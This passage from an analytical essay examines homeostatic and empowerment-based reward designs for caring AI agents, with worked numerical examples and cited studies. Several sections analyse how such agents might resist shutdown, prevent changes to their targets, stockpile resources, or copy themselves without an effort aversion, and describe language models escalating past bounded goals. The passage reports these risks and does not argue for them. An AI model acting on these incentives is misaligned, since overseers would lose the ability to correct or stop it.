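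If helping uses up the agent's own resources, lowering s makes it more generous. In the earlier example, two agents are 3 units of energy short in total, and w = 0.5. At s = 1, the agent takes a deficit of 1 and leaves its partner with 2. At s = 0.1, it takes 2.5 and leaves 0.5, and at s = 0 it takes the whole deficit.

An agent with s = 0 may still look after itself. Suppose a robot with an almost flat battery feeds a partner whose drive is 4. If it delivers a meal first, the partner's drive falls to 0 for one step, but then the robot stops for good, and the drive rises to 9 and stays there. If it recharges first, the partner's drive stays at 4 for one more step and is 0 from then on. With γ = 0.9 and w = 1, delivering the meal first is worth −4.1 and recharging first is worth 3.6, so the robot recharges.

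This works only if the calculation still counts the partner's hunger after the robot stops. If the calculation ended when the robot stopped, delivering the meal would be worth 4, and the robot would let its battery run out.

### Does caring require a vulnerable body?

Some researchers think an agent's own needs make caring possible. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) argue that an intelligent machine should have its own overarching goal of self-preservation, as living things do. Homeostasis might then give the machine a source of motivation and something like feelings, which it could use to evaluate its behaviour.

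Man and Damasio want to build these machines from soft materials, with bodies that have to stay within a narrow range of conditions. They start the design by "introducing vulnerability" instead of adding armour or computing power (quoted in *Mind the matter*). They also suggest two rules for a well-behaved robot: feel good, and feel empathy (quoted in the blog post *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence*, SelfAwarePatterns, 2019). These correspond roughly to the agent's own drive and the coupling term in the formula above.

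Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing antisocial robots*, apply the idea to AI safety. They argue that work on artificial empathy has focused on recognising and displaying emotions, and that this promotes sociopathic behaviour. They conclude that AI must be vulnerable as well as fully empathic. Damasio, a co-author of both papers, says in Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that an empathic AI must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

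The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Recognising that someone is in need doesn't give a machine a motive to help.
2. A machine gets that motive only if harm to others affects it the way harm to itself does.
3. Nothing can harm a machine that has no needs of its own.

It follows that a machine has to be vulnerable before it can care about anyone.

The coupling simulations support the first premise in tasks where the agent gains nothing from helping. The other two are harder to defend together, because they rely on different meanings of "harm". If any rise in drive counts as harm, an agent with s = 0 is harmed whenever its partner goes hungry, so the third premise is false. If only damage to the agent's own body counts as harm, the second premise is false, because that agent has no bodily needs but still has a motive to help.

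Yoshida and Man's experiments don't settle whether an agent needs a drive of its own, because the Possessor's own drive was part of the formula in all four conditions. In the food-sharing task, a Possessor that gave its own drive no weight (s = 0) would always pass the food and starve after about 15 steps, just as the Partner did when the Possessor always ate. The Possessor therefore needs a self term to keep both agents alive, but only because its body can starve.

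Short of killing it, hunger makes an agent less able to look after itself only in Yoshida and Man's field task. Coupled agents also helped in the food-sharing task, where a hungry Possessor can pass food as easily as a full one, so helping didn't depend on hunger impairing agents in this way.

A body can help an agent understand others, though. The Possessor with a self-decoder used what it learned about its own hunger to infer its Partner's. But a designer could instead train the decoder on recordings of partners whose energy is known, which would also work for partners with different bodies.

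Defenders could reply that an agent with s = 0 treats hunger only as a number, whereas one that has been hungry knows why hunger is bad. The formalism can't test this, because it describes only behaviour. The reply also raises an ethical problem. *Artificial consciousness* reports a call for a moratorium until 2050 on research into artificial consciousness, because conscious machines might suffer. A vulnerable machine that feels nothing doesn't know why hunger is bad either, and if it does feel something, its designer may have created another being that suffers. *Artificial consciousness* also mentions proposals for machines that are conscious but don't suffer, but a machine that never minded its own deficits would lack the understanding of hunger that vulnerability was supposed to provide.

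Crable describes a simpler version of the proposal, in which undesired actions upset internal variables representing an AI's "integrity" or "health", and good actions stabilise them. The designer decides which actions are good, so the variables work like an ordinary reward for good behaviour. The AI could learn nothing from its "health" about other people's needs that the designer hadn't already put in.

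### Caring for others because they are useful

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) argues that care doesn't require a coupling term. It starts from an agent that is part of its environment and will die unless it keeps working to stay alive. To survive for long in an unpredictable world, the agent should keep as many options open as possible. Other agents can give it more options by sharing information and resources, so it has a reason to keep them alive and capable.

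*Empowerment* measures an agent's options by how much influence its actions have over its future. In a world without chance, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations the agent can reach within a given time. For example, an agent that can reach 8 rooms in that time has an empowerment of 3 bits. A dead agent has zero empowerment because it can no longer affect its future.

For example, suppose a robot can reach 8 rooms by itself, or 32 if its partner unlocks some doors. The partner will die unless the robot feeds it, and feeding it uses enough energy to halve the number of rooms the robot can reach.

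| Situation | Empowerment if the robot feeds its partner | Empowerment if it lets the partner die |
|---|---|---|
| The partner can unlock the doors | 4 bits | 3 bits |
| An injury stops the partner unlocking doors | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| The robot has its own keys | 4 bits | 5 bits |
| The partner would lock half of the 8 rooms | 1 bit | 3 bits |

The robot feeds its partner only in the first row. It has no motive to do so when the partner can't help, when the robot no longer needs help, when the partner gets in its way, or when the benefit arrives too late. For example, a robot that looks only 10 steps ahead assigns no value to a door that its partner will unlock in 20 steps. With additive coupling, the partner's relief would have the same value to the robot in every row.

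Christov-Moore and colleagues limit their claim to agents that depend on one another enough. They acknowledge that agents that see options as something to compete for may restrict others, but argue that this often backfires in the long run. That may be true among equals, but eldercare is the first use they list for caring machines, and a bedridden patient may do little to widen a robot's options.

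Their answer is that the boundary of the self can move. An agent may come to treat others as part of itself if their behaviour is reliable, well coordinated with its own and helpful to its future. The agent's empowerment would then include the patient's, and the agent would have learned this coupling instead of having it written in by the designer. But reliability is a poor guide to who needs care. A confused patient is hard to predict, and a robot could make a patient more predictable by restricting what the patient can do.

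The paper proposes a framework but doesn't test it in its own simulation. It cites an earlier study in which an agent gave up some of its freedom of action so that a pet could move around more. The agent maximised the variety of its future paths and had no explicit goal of helping. But it made room for the pet when the pet's states were part of its representation, so variety in the pet's movements could count towards the agent's objective, which is close to having a coupling term.

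Christov-Moore and colleagues treat the coupling simulations as their most directly relevant evidence. The results count against the idea that mortality is enough to make agents help, because the uncoupled agents were also mortal and didn't help. But the simulations aren't a fair test of empowerment, because the agents had a different reward.

### Would the agent resist shutdown?

Giving a machine a goal of self-preservation may also make it resist being switched off, but homeostatic reward doesn't automatically have this effect. As explained earlier, if no further reward follows, stopping is worth the same as staying at the present drive forever. An agent at its set point therefore loses nothing when someone switches it off, but a hungry agent can lose a lot. With γ = 0.9, the rat about to eat three pellets would lose a total reward of 8.51.

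Coupling can give even a well-fed agent a reason to resist shutdown. If its partner has a deficit of 2 and w = 0.5, feeding the partner until it is full earns the agent a reward of 2, which it loses if it is shut down first. The agent may have a reason to keep running even when the partner is full. Suppose the partner's hunger still counts toward the agent's reward after shutdown, and without the agent the partner's drive would be 9 from the next step on. Shutdown then reduces the agent's reward by 4.5. A designer can prevent this loss by arranging for someone else to feed the partner, as long as the agent's predictions account for that.

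Other terms in the reward can matter more. If an agent also earns 1 point for every step it works, its future work is worth 10 points at a discount factor of γ = 0.9, all of which it loses if it is shut down. Designers may also penalise death to make an agent look after itself. If the program treats shutdown as death and the penalty is 20 points, an agent at its set point would accept a loss of almost 20 points to keep running. The designer can avoid this by coding shutdown and death as separate events.

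Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show that the sign of an agent's rewards can determine whether it avoids or seeks death. They study versions of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that no real computer could run. In their model, dying is equivalent to receiving zero reward forever. They prove that an agent that knows how its environment works avoids certain, immediate death if its rewards are never negative, and seeks death if they are always negative.

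An agent that earns a reward of 0.8 at every step, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, values living on at 8 and death at 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, living on is worth −2 and death is still worth 0, so the agent now prefers to die at once. The subtraction doesn't change how the agent ranks two endless lives.

Homeostatic rewards can be positive or negative, so neither theorem applies directly, but the agent's incentive to avoid shutdown is still sensitive to a constant added to every reward. If that constant is 0.1, a permanently satisfied agent loses 1 point by being shut down, and if it is -0.1, the agent gains 1 point. A training program that subtracts the average reward from each reward could introduce such a shift without the designer noticing.

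Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety device, because an agent would destroy itself once it became capable of it. They acknowledge that such an agent would also be dangerous and would need a safe way to destroy itself.

An agent that maximises empowerment has a stronger reason to resist shutdown, because shutdown removes all its options and so reduces its empowerment to zero, whether or not it is hungry. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with a motive to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that powerful machines with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable machines may accept correction more readily because they share people's priorities. But those priorities include staying alive, which is the same motive that might lead a machine to resist.

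They also expect mortal agents to learn caution from experiencing things they can't undo. An agent may learn this way from a broken sensor, but it can't learn from its own death, because their agents don't get a reset. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI becomes more confident that its surroundings are safe each time it survives a risk. Close escapes could therefore make a mortal agent bolder. For example, if an agent initially thinks it equally likely that it faces no risk or a 10% risk of death at each step, then after surviving ten steps it thinks there is only a 26% chance that it faces the risk.

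All of these calculations describe an agent that maximises its reward, which a trained agent may not do. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) distinguishes the objective used to train a system from any objective the system itself uses to choose actions. The two can differ, as people's goals differ from what evolution selected for. Yoshida and Man's runs ended only at a time limit or after an agent's energy had gone out of bounds. An agent trained this way has never been switched off while well fed, so it might treat shutdown as harmless or as another sign of starvation. A designer would have to test this by giving agents a way to avoid shutdown and varying their hunger.

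### Are goals safer when they can be satisfied?

Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argues that homeostatic goals are safer than goals an agent can pursue without limit, because the agent can reach a point where it has enough. An AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible never stops, but one with the goal of making 100 can stop once it has them. An agent with several homeostatic goals also has a reason to stop pursuing one when others become more urgent. Pihlakas expects such an agent to be easier to interrupt.

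Pihlakas's example formula doesn't guarantee this last benefit. It penalises the weighted sum of squared deviations at each step, so the reward depends on the size of the deviations rather than on changes in them. An agent with a permanent deviation of 1 would receive −1 at every step, for a discounted total of −10 at γ = 0.9. If shutdown is worth 0, the agent would accept interruption, but it would also gain by switching itself off.

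The agent might also resist changes to its targets. *Research agenda for training aligned AIs* warns that agents with unbounded rewards may resist or reverse corrections when people's needs change. Agents with bounded goals can have the same problem. If an agent's level and target are both 10 and the designer moves the target to 12, its penalty rises from 0 to 4 until it adjusts, so it would do better to prevent the change.

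A satisfied agent may still act, because it may need to prevent future shortages. Suppose an agent is at its set point and will stay there unless its food supply fails, after which its drive will be 16 forever. The table shows the discounted average of its expected future drive, which is also the most it could gain by removing the risk.

| Chance of losing the supply at each step | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
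|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.47 | 8.04 |
| 0.1% | 0.16 | 1.46 |
| 0.01% | 0.02 | 0.16 |

With γ = 0.99, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.1% is worth 6.58, more than a starving rat with a deficit of 3 gets from a pellet. Stockpiling food could achieve this, and the set point doesn't limit the stockpile, because drive measures only the energy inside the agent's body. The total benefit is limited, and each tenfold cut in risk is worth less than the one before. Even a small penalty for taking precautions would eventually make further ones not worthwhile, but without any penalty the agent has no reason to stop adding them.

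A commenter on Pihlakas's post describes how an AI could get around an aversion to effort. An AI whose goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, and which has a slight aversion to all effort, wouldn't build a fortress around the bin. But it could easily make a copy of itself without the aversion, and the copy would build the fortress to make the paperclips slightly safer.

Pihlakas agrees that this could happen but argues that the original agent would be accountable for what its copy did, and that a well-designed copy would have many goals and see diminishing returns from building walls. Pihlakas therefore treats homeostasis as necessary but not sufficient for safety. This seems reasonable, but it means that much of the safety comes from accountability and the agent's other goals, neither of which a set point provides.

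Agents may also fail to keep to a bounded goal even when they appear to understand it. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested the language models Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on simple text simulations. Each model had ten runs of 100 steps in each simulation and could see the full history of its actions and rewards.

In one simulation, the model had to keep a single variable near a target. At each step, the variable changed by a random amount between −5 and 3, and the model chose how much to add. Since the random change averaged −1, the model needed to add about 1 unit per step. It earned 1 point for each unit it added, but once the variable was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of deviation. At 11 units above the target, adding one more unit would earn 1 point but increase the penalty by 10 points. Another simulation had two such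 variables, which changed independently.

In these and two other resource-management simulations, the models often behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then went wrong, although some runs succeeded throughout. In some failures, a model pushed a variable far past its target or added more and more at each step. In others, it neglected one goal or repeated a pattern of actions the task didn't call for. The models could wait without adding anything when they controlled one variable, but had trouble doing so with two.

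Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that these failures resemble runaway optimisation. They also suggest that the models were imitating their own earlier actions, which could explain the escalation without any drive to maximise. The models received their rewards as text and did not train on them, so the tests don't show how an agent trained on homeostatic reward would behave. Both models are also far weaker than those of late 2026.

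The difficulty of managing two variables at once matters most for coupling. Pihlakas and Kuriakose note that the readings in such a task could come from another body, such as a person's. An agent that manages its own battery well when alone might neglect either the battery or the person once it has to monitor both. Leaving the battery out of the reward wouldn't solve this, because the agent would still have to recharge to care for the person.
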